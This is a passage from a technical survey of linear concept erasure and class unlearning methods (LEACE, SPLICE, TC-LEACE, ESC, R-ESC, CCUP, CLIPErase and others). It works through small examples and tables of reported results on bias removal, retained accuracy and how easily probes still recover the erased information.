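Erasing gender can also damage the prediction of professions because the two are correlated in the data. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to the LEACE problem. Let D be the cross-covariance between the embeddings and the labels of a task that the user wants to protect. Their method, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), finds the smallest edit with

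PC = 0 and PD = D.

The first condition requires the edit to remove the concept's covariance with the embedding, and the second requires it to leave the task's covariance unchanged. Both can hold only if removing the concept does not require removing any direction associated with the task.

Suppose the 16 animals also have labels for a task, and D points along (0, 1). LEACE would change that direction to (1, 1), but SPLICE must keep it at (0, 1) to protect the task. In this case, SPLICE sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2, which is larger than LEACE's.

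Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections with the same null space lead to the same predictions if someone refits a linear classifier afterwards without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the example, the outputs (0, x₂) and (x₂, x₂) both contain just the number x₂, so a new classifier can rescale its weights to use either one. SPLICE, LEACE and SAL therefore lead to different predictions only if the later layers stay frozen or the refitting includes a penalty.

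Language models are the main case in which the later layers stay frozen. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three of Meta's Llama language models and measured what influenced whether they continued a sentence about a worker with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotype (a plumber is probably a man) and keep that of fact (a waiter is a man, a waitress is a woman). The table shows the factor by which each one-point rise in a word's stereotype or factual score multiplied the odds of "he". A value of 1 means no influence.

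| Model | Influence | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Fact | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the influence of stereotype, and SPLICE kept more of the influence of fact. In two of the three models, however, SPLICE raised the influence of fact well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee preserving behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE can distort the embeddings and sometimes fails in middle layers. They have no theory that predicts when it will beat LEACE.

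*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) explains the distortion geometrically for a single pair of directions. Let v be the unit vector to remove, u the unit vector to keep, and ρ their dot product. Removing v orthogonally shrinks u to length √(1 − ρ²). An oblique map can keep u intact, but it must then stretch some other vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.6 this factor is 1.25, which is probably tolerable. At ρ = 0.99 it is about 7, and the map greatly magnifies any noise in the stretched direction.

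### Erasing within each task class

He and colleagues argue that when a task and a concept are strongly associated, as a collapsed lung and a chest tube are in their radiographs, the target itself is wrong. Suppose that a linear score for the diagnosis is higher by d, on average, for images with a collapsed lung, whether or not a tube is present. Let m₁ be the average score of images that show a tube but no collapsed lung, and m₀ that of images with neither. Guarding the tube makes the overall averages with and without a tube equal. Since 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others show a collapsed lung, this gives

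m₁ + 0.88d = m₀ + 0.11d, and so m₁ = m₀ − 0.77d.

Erasure therefore lowers the scores of images with a tube by 0.77d relative to images without one. A patient with a collapsed lung and a tube scores 0.23d above a healthy patient without a tube, instead of d. SPLICE cannot avoid this, because the equation follows from PC = 0 alone.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), requires images with and without a tube to have equal mean embeddings only within each diagnosis. It uses the LEACE formula with different labels and removes at most two directions. The edited embeddings still reveal as much about the tube as the diagnosis does, which He and colleagues consider acceptable when the embeddings are shared to predict the diagnosis.

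They scored the results by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The attack on the tube used the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of the collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
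| Detection of the tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detection of the tube, over all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost with LEACE. It made the tube easier to detect over all images, as its design allows, but not among patients with the same diagnosis. When He and colleagues refitted linear classifiers after SPLICE, the results differed from those after LEACE by at most 0.009, in agreement with the theorem about refitting.

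TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong association between the attributes. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the overall gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE causes when the compared images differ in the erased attribute. A formula based only on the original embeddings explained 92% to 96% of the variation in that loss across pairs, so users can estimate the loss in advance.

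### Removing more than the means

Other work uses LEACE as a first step, then removes information that nonlinear classifiers could still use. One variant of *MANCE* (2026) applies LEACE to equalise the class means, then removes up to two of the directions in which the two classes' variances differ most. The second step addresses cases like the cats and dogs that share a mean but have different spreads. Together the two steps remove at most about three directions from embeddings with 768 to 5,376 dimensions. An iterative procedure then searches for any remaining information about the concept.

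Exact erasure can also remove far too much. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) considers a "concept" that is itself a whole embedding from a second, expert model, with as many coordinates as the embedding being edited. If the cross-covariance matrix C is invertible, the only matrix P that satisfies PC = 0 is the zero matrix, so LEACE replaces every embedding with the mean. This happens even if the covariances are tiny, because the constraint treats weak and strong associations alike. For embeddings from trained models, the paper therefore uses a regularised version that gives up exact erasure.

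## ESC and the main directions of the forgotten data

LEACE needs labelled embeddings from inside and outside the concept to compute its eraser. But a company that receives a deletion request may no longer have the rest of its training data, sometimes because privacy rules forbid keeping it. Erasing Space Concept (ESC), a method by Lee and colleagues, needs only the forget set. It edits only the embedding that enters the classifier's head.

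### How ESC computes its projection

Let h(x) be the embedding of image x, with d coordinates. ESC has four steps:

1. Pass each forget image through the frozen network once, and set the embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix Z.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ, with the largest singular values first.
3. Drop the first k columns of U, where k = pd/100 and p is a percentage that the user chooses. Call the remaining matrix B.
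4. Replace the embedding of every later image, forgotten or retained, with BBᵀh(x), and pass the result to the head.

The columns of U span the whole space, so BBᵀ equals I − QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are the k dropped directions. ESC is therefore an orthogonal projection. Lee and colleagues set p between 1% and 3% because much larger values also erase retained classes. In a 512-dimensional layer, setting p to 1.7% drops about nine directions.

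Later deletion requests add no computation when the model runs, because the successive matrices multiply into one. Lee and colleagues tested successive deletions with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the retained classes was 93.0% after ten classes were deleted one after another, against 93.2% when they were deleted together. ESC can also use new images of the forgotten classes if the original ones are gone, though less reliably. When Lee and colleagues computed the directions from test images instead of training images, a new linear probe recognised 31.7% of the forgotten classes' training images, up from 0.4%.

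The projection sits between the network and its head. An engineer can fold it into the head's weights, but the layer below still produces the original embeddings, which anyone who has the weights can read. ESC therefore suits a model that people can reach only through a service. Lee and colleagues leave merging the projection into the rest of the network as an open problem.

### Large directions and distinguishing directions

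The first direction that ESC drops is the u with the largest average of (u · z)² over the forget embeddings z. If m is their mean, this average equals

(u · m)² + the variance of the forget embeddings along u.

This expression does not include the retained classes. LEACE instead uses the difference between the mean inside the concept and the mean outside it. If every image in the data set has the same large value along some direction, ESC gives that direction a high priority, while LEACE leaves it unchanged.

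ESC doesn't subtract a mean before the decomposition, so when the forget embeddings lie far from zero on the same side, the first direction points almost straight at their mean, m. Lee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the features of every pair of classes before any edit, which suggests that much of m may have little to do with the forgotten class.

Suppose a classifier has three equally common classes, including cats, and all images of a class have the same embedding. Each embedding has two nonzero coordinates of equal value, the first shared by all classes and the second specific to its class. The embeddings of any two classes therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.5. To forget cats, ESC removes the direction u = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, and half of u's squared length lies along the shared coordinate.

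| Class | Original | After ESC | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (½, −½, 1, 0) | (1, ⅓, ⅚, −⅙) |
| Ship | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, 0, 1) | (1, ⅓, −⅙, ⅚) |

LEACE moves the cat embeddings to the midpoint between dogs and ships, so cats and the other images have the same mean. ESC deletes the largest part of the cat embeddings and moves them to zero. The last two coordinates then add up to 0 for a cat and 1 for any other image, so a linear classifier still detects every cat.

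Real networks behave similarly. Lee and colleagues report that the forgotten class's embeddings end up close to zero. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained linear detectors to separate forgotten classes from retained ones after ESC. The detectors had an average AUROC of 0.924 (guessing gives 0.5) across 21 combinations of model, data set and number of forgotten classes.

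This weakness matters less when ESC deletes many classes at once, because they can all collapse towards zero together. A probe can then detect that an image belongs to a forgotten class without identifying which one. If ESC deletes only one class, detecting that an image comes from a forgotten class also identifies the class. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *SCOPE* that after ESC deleted 20 classes of CIFAR-100 from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, a probe trained to tell those 20 apart was right 8.1% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

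### Why the retained classes usually survive

In the example, ESC removes a quarter of the squared length of every dog and ship embedding. But it subtracts the same vector, (½, ½, 0, 0), from each of them, so the difference between a dog and a ship embedding is still (0, 0, 1, −1). Embeddings in every retained class can have a large component along a direction that doesn't help tell the classes apart.

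The existing head can also still tell dogs from ships after the change. In networks trained long enough, each class's weight vector tends to point in the same direction as the class's mean embedding minus the overall mean. Here that gives weights proportional to (0, 2, −1, −1) for cat, (0, −1, 2, −1) for dog and (0, −1, −1, 2) for ship. A dog's scores for cat, dog and ship change from −1, 2 and −1 to −2, 2.5 and −0.5, so "dog" still scores 3 higher than "ship". A cat now scores 0 for every class, so its label depends only on the head's biases.

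This works because dogs and ships overlap equally with the dropped direction. Suppose instead that the embeddings of two retained classes have length 1 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 with that direction. Dropping the direction removes their 0.4 difference along it and shortens the first embedding to 44% of its length and the second to 87%. We should therefore expect problems when some retained classes are very similar to the forgotten one.

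The results mostly fit. Lee and colleagues found that a vision transformer lost no accuracy on the retained classes of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects. In their supplementary tests, the same type of network lost 5.8 percentage points on a collection of 200 bird species and 9.2 points on photographs of 100 celebrities. A new probe's accuracy on the retained bird species fell further, from 82.0% to 68.5%, so refitting the head would not have repaired the damage.

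*SCOPE* derives a minimum cost for any fixed linear edit. If wᵣ is the head's weight vector for retained class r, dropping a direction v of length 1 changes that class's score for an embedding z by (wᵣ · v)(v · z). Assume that the retained embeddings have a mean square of 1 along every direction and no correlation between perpendicular ones. The mean squared change, added up over the retained classes, is then

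Σᵣ (wᵣ · v)².

Assume also that every class has the same Gaussian spread around its mean. To make several forgotten classes indistinguishable, a linear map has to send the differences between their means to zero. This changes the retained classes' outputs by at least the sum above for each of the perpendicular directions that span those differences. The change is zero only if the retained classes' weights have no component along any of these directions. In every network that *SCOPE* examined, the directions lay almost entirely within the space spanned by those weights.

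The formula counts every change in a score as damage, even when all the retained scores move together. In the cat example, it calculates a damage of 1 for dropping u, although the labels of the dogs and ships don't change. The formula still predicted the score changes that ESC caused closely, with a median R² of 0.99 across the data sets and networks tested.

*SCOPE* also shows how much ESC's performance varies. The table gives results for 20 forgotten classes. The combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the retained classes and error on the forgotten ones, so it is high only if both are high. Swin-T is a type of vision transformer, and VCTK is a collection of speech recordings whose classes are speakers.

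| Data set and network | Combined score, retrained model | Combined score, ESC | Probe accuracy among the forgotten classes, ESC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 8.1% |
| VGGFace2-200 (faces), Swin-T | 98.8 | 92.1 | 61.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin-T | 67.3 | 55.8 | 77.6% |
| VCTK, Swin-T | 97.6 | 80.3 | 91.6% |

On the speech recordings, ESC lowered the combined score by 17 points and left the forgotten speakers easy to tell apart. The two Tiny-ImageNet results show that ESC is not always safe on images of everyday objects either. The outcome also depends on the network and the number of classes to forget.

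Hatami and colleagues instead try to preserve the features that retained classes share. Their method represents a class mainly by its mean embedding, and they acknowledge that this may fail if a class's images form several separate clusters. ESC can capture such clusters because it decomposes the embeddings of all the forgotten data, but each extra direction it removes may also matter to a retained class.

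### ESC-T and the cost of a lighter edit

ESC drops whole directions. A second version, ESC with Training (ESC-T), deletes only some of the numbers within them. It multiplies U, entry by entry, by a mask M of the same size:

B = U ⊙ M,

and again replaces each embedding with BBᵀh(x). Every entry of M starts at 1, so at first the edit changes nothing.

ESC-T then trains the mask M on the forget images while the network stays frozen. Each gradient step changes M to increase the cross-entropy loss only on images that the classifier still labels correctly. After each step, ESC-T clips the entries of M to [0, 1]. Without clipping, a few extreme entries can make the classifier confidently wrong on all the forget images, which ends training before it identifies the other entries that matter. After training, entries above a threshold of about 0.7 to 0.8 become 1 and the rest become 0.

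ESC-T requires light training, so it is not a closed-form method. For an embedding 512 numbers wide, its mask has 262,144 entries. ESC-T still needs no retained images, but unlike ESC, it uses the labels of the forget images.

The table shows Lee and colleagues' results on test images. The last two columns give the accuracy of a new linear probe on the forgotten classes.

| Data set | Retained accuracy, original | Retained accuracy, ESC | Retained accuracy, ESC-T | Probe on forgotten classes, ESC | Probe on forgotten classes, ESC-T |
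|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 8.2% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 74.2% | 76.7% | 0.6% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet | 80.3% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Bird species | 85.0% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 90.3% | 81.1% | 89.9% | 0.4% | 54.9% |

ESC-T restored most of the accuracy on the retained classes that ESC lost on faces, and more than half of what it lost on birds. But it also made the forgotten classes easier to recover. On ImageNet and the faces, a new probe recognised about half of the forgotten classes' images.

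One likely reason is that training stops once the existing head fails, whatever a new head could still learn. Another lies in the matrix itself. Take U with columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If ESC drops the first column, the edit is the matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which has rank 1 and destroys one direction for good. If ESC-T deletes only the second number in that column, the result is

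BBᵀ, with rows (1, −½) and (−½, ½).

This matrix has an inverse, so it isn't a projection and destroys no information. The old head may fail on the distorted embeddings, but a new linear classifier can undo the distortion. A mask that deletes more entries may remove some directions completely, but the training doesn't require this.

### R-ESC and random targets

*R-ESC* (2026) addresses both the damage to retained classes and the traces that ESC leaves behind. It represents each class by a prototype, the mean of the class's embeddings. Computing the prototypes requires one pass through the data and no singular value decomposition. R-ESC first applies a projection that reduces the correlation between the forgotten and retained prototypes, so that erasure interferes less with the retained classes. It then blends each forgotten prototype into several randomly chosen retained ones.

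In the cat example, R-ESC would move about half the cats to the dogs' position, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the other half to the ships', (1, 0, 0, 1). Their mean would then be (1, 0, ½, ½), the same as the mean of the dogs and ships together, which meets the condition for linear guardedness. LEACE also makes the means equal, but it leaves the cats between the dogs and ships instead of among them, so a nonlinear classifier can still find them.

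R-ESC improves on ESC by a large margin when there is only one class to forget. *Forgotten but Recognizable* compares the two methods with new linear probes, using the same combined score of retained accuracy and forgotten-class error. R-ESC raised the score from 52.8 to 84.6 on CIFAR-100, from 52.7 to 74.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, and from 49.2 to 93.6 on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes.

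R-ESC is more complicated than ESC. It needs samples of the retained classes to compute their prototypes. Its edit also depends on the input, so no single matrix can express it and an engineer can't fold it into the next layer. The minimum damage to retained classes in *SCOPE* applies only to fixed linear maps, so it doesn't apply to R-ESC, but accuracy on those classes can still fall. On CIFAR-100, a new probe's accuracy on them was 77.9% after R-ESC deleted one class and 69.6% after it deleted 20.

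Moving a class's mean also leaves the spread of its embeddings unchanged, and a nonlinear detector can still use that spread to pick out the relocated cats. Small neural networks separated forgotten from retained classes with an average AUROC of 0.891 after R-ESC, compared with 0.943 after ESC. R-ESC helped even less in object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. After R-ESC deleted five classes from an object detector trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs, a new probe's average precision on those classes fell only from 63.4% to 55.1%.

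## Removing a class from CLIP by its name

A class can be removed from CLIP using only its name, whereas ESC requires pictures of the class. This works because the embedding of a caption such as "A photo of a dog." can also serve as the concept direction for pictures. Needing only a name is convenient because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data. Kravets and Namboodiri (2024), in *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, point out that outsiders therefore cannot tell which images CLIP was trained on, or compare an edited model with a retrained reference.

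Captions also make output suppression harder. In an ordinary classifier, an engineer can remove the output for "cat". *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code* (2023) notes that a CLIP-style model has a virtually infinite number of classes, because any text can define one. An engineer can remove "cat" from a list of captions, but a user who writes their own captions can add it back, so the edit has to change the embeddings.

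### Projecting out a name

Let the columns of a matrix T_f be the embeddings of the captions to forget, each scaled to length 1. The null-space projection is

P = I − T_f (T_fᵀT_f)⁻¹ T_fᵀ.

For a single caption t, this reduces to I − ttᵀ. Captions are rarely at right angles to each other, so when there are several, the inverse in the middle corrects for their overlap. After the edit, every image embedding has a dot product of zero with every forgotten caption.

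The edit also changes the scores of other captions. If a retained caption r has cosine c with the forgotten caption t, its score for an image x changes from r · x to

r · x − c (t · x).

Captions that resemble the forgotten one therefore lose the most. Suppose we forget "Norfolk terrier" and then classify a picture of a Norwich terrier, a very similar breed.

| Caption | Cosine with "Norfolk terrier" | Score before | Score after |
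|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Norwich terrier | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| Beagle | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.082 |

The prediction changes from the correct breed to "beagle". *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for images broken down into a sum of concepts. Removing one concept changes another caption's score by at most the overlap between that concept and the caption, multiplied by the amount of the concept in the image.

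The forgotten caption can also still have the highest score, even at zero, if the subtraction makes every other caption's score negative. This is unlikely with a long list of varied captions, but possible with a short list of similar ones.

### How CCUP balances three goals

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, soften the projection to protect retained classes. Their method, Consistent Class Unlearning Projection (CCUP), also takes the retained captions, as the columns of a matrix T_r. It finds the matrix W that minimises

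‖W − I‖² + λ‖W T_f‖² + μ‖W T_r − T_r‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term keeps W near the identity, so that it changes embeddings as little as possible. The second shrinks the forgotten captions, and the third keeps the retained captions where they are. The user sets the weights λ and μ. Closed-form edits to image generators protect other concepts with a similar term.

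To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to W to zero:

(W − I) + λ W T_f T_fᵀ + μ (W T_r − T_r) T_rᵀ = 0.

Collecting the terms that contain W gives

W = (I + μ T_r T_rᵀ)(I + λ T_f T_fᵀ + μ T_r T_rᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the two added terms cannot cancel the identity. With λ = 0, W is the identity and nothing changes. With μ = 0, W approaches the null-space projection as λ grows.

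The effect of λ is easiest to see for a single forgotten caption t at right angles to all the retained ones. In that case T_rᵀt = 0, so the matrix in the second bracket turns t into (1 + λ)t. Its inverse turns t into t/(1 + λ), and the first bracket leaves the result unchanged:

W t = t / (1 + λ).

With λ = 9, a tenth of the forgotten direction remains, and an image's score for the class shrinks by the same factor. In the earlier example, an image scored 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". Forgetting "dog" with λ = 9 lowers the "dog" score to 0.08 and leaves the "cat" score at 0.6, because the two captions are at right angles. Any λ above ⅓ would change the label from "dog" to "cat".

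When forgotten and retained captions overlap, removing one conflicts with preserving the other. For example, if the forgotten caption is (1, 0), the retained one is (0.6, 0.8), and λ is again 9, then without the third term W moves the retained caption to (0.06, 0.8). With μ = 1, W moves the retained caption only to (0.28, 0.8). But the first coordinate is also the score for the forgotten class, so protecting the retained caption preserves more of that score. As both weights grow, W approaches a matrix that maps the forgotten captions to zero and leaves the retained ones unchanged, if such a matrix exists. SPLICE imposes a similar pair of conditions on covariances.

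To classify an image, CCUP multiplies the image's embedding by W, rescales the result to length 1 and compares it with the original caption embeddings. An engineer can fold W into the last layer of the image encoder and leave the text encoder unchanged, but as with ESC, the features before that layer remain readable.

For any finite λ, W is invertible, so a new linear classifier could undo the edit, as with some ESC-T masks. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) describes training such a classifier as one of the usual ways to adapt CLIP to a task. CCUP stops CLIP from matching images to the class name, but it does not make the class undetectable to a linear classifier.

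### What CCUP forgot and what it cost

Mishra and colleagues tested CCUP on ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. On four data sets of cars, dogs, flowers and everyday objects, they made the model forget 40% of the classes at once. They also made it forget 50 of the 200 bird species in CUB and ten of the 50 kinds of animal in AWA2.

| Data set | Forgotten classes, before | Forgotten classes, after | Retained classes, before | Retained classes, after |
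|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 82.23% | 0.38% | 81.45% | 75.42% |
| Stanford Dogs | 80.38% | 0.00% | 60.18% | 50.30% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 83.76% | 0.00% | 95.13% | 94.44% |
| Oxford Flowers | 71.80% | 0.00% | 70.50% | 69.10% |
| CUB (birds) | 40.94% | 0.00% | 38.50% | 25.60% |
| AWA2 (animals) | 89.64% | 0.00% | 92.49% | 88.32% |

CLIP almost completely stopped recognising the forgotten classes, but it also became less accurate on the retained ones. Its accuracy fell by a third on the retained birds and a sixth on the retained dogs, but by less than one percentage point on the everyday objects. This is roughly as expected from the overlap between captions. Names of dog breeds probably have similar embeddings, and those of the 48 forgotten breeds can span most of what the other 72 have in common. Accuracy on the retained flowers fell only slightly, perhaps because flower names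 have less in common, even though the classes are all flowers.

Deleting the forgotten classes' names from the list of captions would also have reduced accuracy on those classes to zero, and it could not have lowered accuracy on the retained classes. CCUP is therefore worth using only when users can write their own captions, and then the edit must also work for other wordings. Kravets and Namboodiri tested this for their own method, which trains CLIP on synthetic images. Accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 66.9% to 4.6% with the usual caption template, and from 52.2% to 13.3% with three other templates.

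The third term of the CCUP objective helps. Removing it lowered accuracy on the retained dogs from 50.3% to 42.5% and on the retained cars from 75.4% to 68.5%. Raising its weight μ further did not help. With λ = 100, increasing μ from 1 to 100 raised accuracy on the forgotten dogs from 7.6% to 18.3% and lowered accuracy on the retained dogs from 58.9% to 57.9%.

Those tests also show that removing the last few percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten dogs considerably lowers accuracy on the retained dogs. In two tests with λ = 100 and μ = 1, accuracy on the forgotten dogs was 4.8% and 7.6%, and accuracy on the retained dogs was 58.9% both times. The main result, with 0.00% accuracy on the forgotten dogs and 50.30% on the retained dogs, presumably comes from stronger settings. A user who can tolerate the model recognising one forgotten dog in fifteen could avoid most of the loss in accuracy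 on the retained dogs.

Forgetting fewer classes does much less harm to accuracy on other classes. When Mishra and colleagues made CLIP forget three dog breeds, its accuracy on those breeds fell from 70.8% to zero, while its accuracy on cars, objects and flowers fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

They also report an "MIA score". The abbreviation normally stands for membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Their score involves no attack. It is the drop in accuracy on the forgotten classes minus the drop on the retained classes. For Stanford Cars, this is

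(82.23 − 0.38) − (81.45 − 75.42) = 75.82.

A higher score is better under this formula. Mishra and colleagues say the opposite when they define the score, but treat high scores as successes in their results. The score also depends on CLIP's initial accuracy on the classes. On CUB it could not have exceeded 40.94 unless accuracy on the retained birds had risen, so CCUP's 28.04 there is not comparable with the 75.82 for cars. None of these scores measures whether someone could detect that a record was in the training data.

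### The gap between text and images

A caption's embedding is an imperfect guide to the embeddings of matching pictures. Text and image embeddings tend to occupy different regions of CLIP's shared space, even though CLIP trains its two encoders to agree. Researchers call this the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds that the gap limits how well a classifier built from text can adapt to new classes, and adds a second classifier built from image embeddings. Lin and colleagues reduce the gap by subtracting the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean text embedding from each caption embedding before comparing them.

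For erasure, the gap means that deleting a name can leave most of the visual concept intact. Suppose that two pictures of dogs each have a cosine of 0.3 with the dog caption and a cosine of 0.8 with each other. Projecting out the caption lowers their dot product to

0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.71.

The squared length of each picture's embedding falls to 0.91, so their cosine similarity is now 0.71/0.91 = 0.78. Searching with the caption no longer finds either picture, but searching with one picture still finds the other almost as easily as before.

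Kravets and Namboodiri observed this pattern after their own edit. When they searched a collection of images for a forgotten class by name, the top result was correct 8.0% of the time, down from 83.3%. When they searched with a picture of the class, the figure fell only from 41.7% to 33.3%, and the share of correct images among the top ten did not fall. They argue that breaking the link between text and image is sufficient, because the original CLIP can also find similar pictures of things it cannot name. That is reasonable if the goal is to stop CLIP from naming a class, but it is not enough for a person's face if a search engine can still match photographs of that person.

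### Adding pictures made by the model

A companion method addresses the gap by adding image directions to the text directions. Mishra, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP*, compute it as follows:

1. Embed the caption of each class to forget.
2. Synthesise one picture per class by adjusting its pixels until its embedding is as close as possible to the caption's. Call the resulting embedding a visual prototype.
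3. Set the k caption embeddings and the k prototypes side by side in a matrix with 512 rows and 2k columns.
4. Use the singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that span these columns, and project them out of the image encoder's last layer.

Mishra and colleagues call the method free of training and data. It needs no real pictures and never adjusts CLIP's weights by gradient steps, but it uses gradients to create the prototypes, so only the last step is in closed form. The prototypes may also miss part of the visual concept, because the optimisation only pulls them towards the caption. Kravets and Namboodiri used a similar procedure and found that the synthetic pictures did not look like the class at all but were enough to unlearn it.

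The method can also make CLIP forget a class in one domain, such as sketches, while keeping it in photographs. It creates the prototypes in the style of that domain and computes a separate edited matrix from them. CLIP then uses the edited matrix for images from that domain and the original matrix for all others.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of seven object classes in four domains, by making CLIP forget three of the classes. When they targeted only photographs, accuracy on those classes fell from 100% to 5.0% in photographs. It stayed at 97.6% in paintings because the paintings never passed through the edited matrix. This selectivity comes from choosing the matrix by domain, so someone has to know each image's domain in advance. A user who could mislabel an image's domain could choose which matrix to apply.

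Forgetting classes in every domain tests the directions themselves. On PACS, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to 18–23%, while accuracy on the retained classes changed little. On DomainNet, which is larger and has six domains, Mishra and colleagues forgot 20 of 40 classes. Accuracy on these fell to 10% or less in every domain, but accuracy on the retained classes also fell, by 4.6 to 14.7 percentage points. Adding image directions therefore did not remove the trade-off between forgetting some classes and retaining others.

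### Edits that train CLIP

Some gradient-based methods for editing CLIP also work from class names alone. The synthetic-image method of Kravets and Namboodiri adds noise to synthetic pictures and trains a few layers to give each noisy picture nearly the same embedding as the clean one. It also trains the text encoder to move the caption's embedding towards the noisy picture's. Across 12 classes forgotten one at a time, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 66.9% to 4.6%, while accuracy on the other classes in the same data set fell only from 64.8% to 64.4%.

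When they trained only the image encoder, accuracy on the forgotten class was still 60.6%. They conclude that CLIP forgets a class only if both encoders change. CCUP is a counterexample, since it makes CLIP forget a class by changing only the image side. It probably works because it removes the direction CLIP uses to score the class, whereas smoothing the image encoder's response to noise may leave that direction intact.

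In *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation*, Kravets and Namboodiri (2025) adapt the space that text and images share, without using synthetic images. According to Mishra and colleagues, the method trains a low-rank change to the projection and protects other classes with detailed descriptions written by a language model. Kravets and Namboodiri report complete removal with every image encoder they tried. In the CCUP paper's comparison, the method also reduced accuracy to zero for three classes at a time. When Mishra and colleagues used it to forget 40% of dog breeds, accuracy fell to 4.8% on those breeds, but it also fell from 60.2% to 15.9% on the retained breeds.

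Single Layer Unlearning Gradient (SLUG) comes closer to a one-step edit. Cai, Tan and Asif designed it to remove things such as a celebrity's identity (*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, 2025). SLUG computes the gradient of a forgetting loss on 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of the person and the gradient of CLIP's usual loss on about 7,900 other pictures, each only once. It selects a layer where the forgetting gradient is large relative to the weights and nearly perpendicular to the other gradient. It then moves that layer's weights along the forgetting gradient, using a ten-step search to decide how far.

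SLUG reduced accuracy on the forgotten person from 73.05% to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 60.12% to 59.96%, but accuracy on a set of celebrity faces fell from 61.38% to 58.32%. As with dogs and birds, the damage was greatest among the classes most similar to the forgotten one. Cai and colleagues say they cannot claim to have erased the identities completely, and that an attacker with access to the weights may recover them.

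*CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains both of CLIP's encoders with a combination of three losses. The first pushes forgotten images away from their captions, the second applies CLIP's original training loss to retained pairs, and the third penalises changes in the model's outputs on retained data. On CIFAR-100, training took 20 passes through the data at about 39 minutes each, or roughly 13 hours on one graphics processor. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 86.08% to zero, while accuracy on the retained classes rose from 72.85% to 90.99%.

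This rise came from training on pictures of the retained classes, which taught the model to classify CIFAR-100 better, and not from the forgetting itself. A simpler method, which only raises the loss on forgotten pairs and lowers it on retained ones, also reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 89.96% on the others. CLIPErase was less successful on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with written descriptions. The share of text searches that returned the right picture as the top result fell from 28.6% to 3.4% for the forgotten concept, but also from 22.8% to 17.7% for everything else.

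CLIPErase changes the text encoder, so it also affects image generators that use this encoder. After CLIPErase removed "apple" from the encoder, an object detector found apples in 2% of the generated pictures, down from 100%. CCUP would not affect these generators, because it leaves the text encoder unchanged.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The table lists some of these results. The figures for text-image space adaptation come from Mishra and colleagues, and the others come from each method's own paper.

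| Method | What it needs | What it forgot | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCUP | Class names | 40% of dog breeds | 80.4% → 0.0% | 60.2% → 50.3% |
| Text-image space adaptation | Class names | 40% of dog breeds | 80.4% → 4.8% | 60.2% → 15.9% |
| Synthetic images | Class names | One dog breed at a time | 59.3% → 4.8% | 51.6% → 51.6% |
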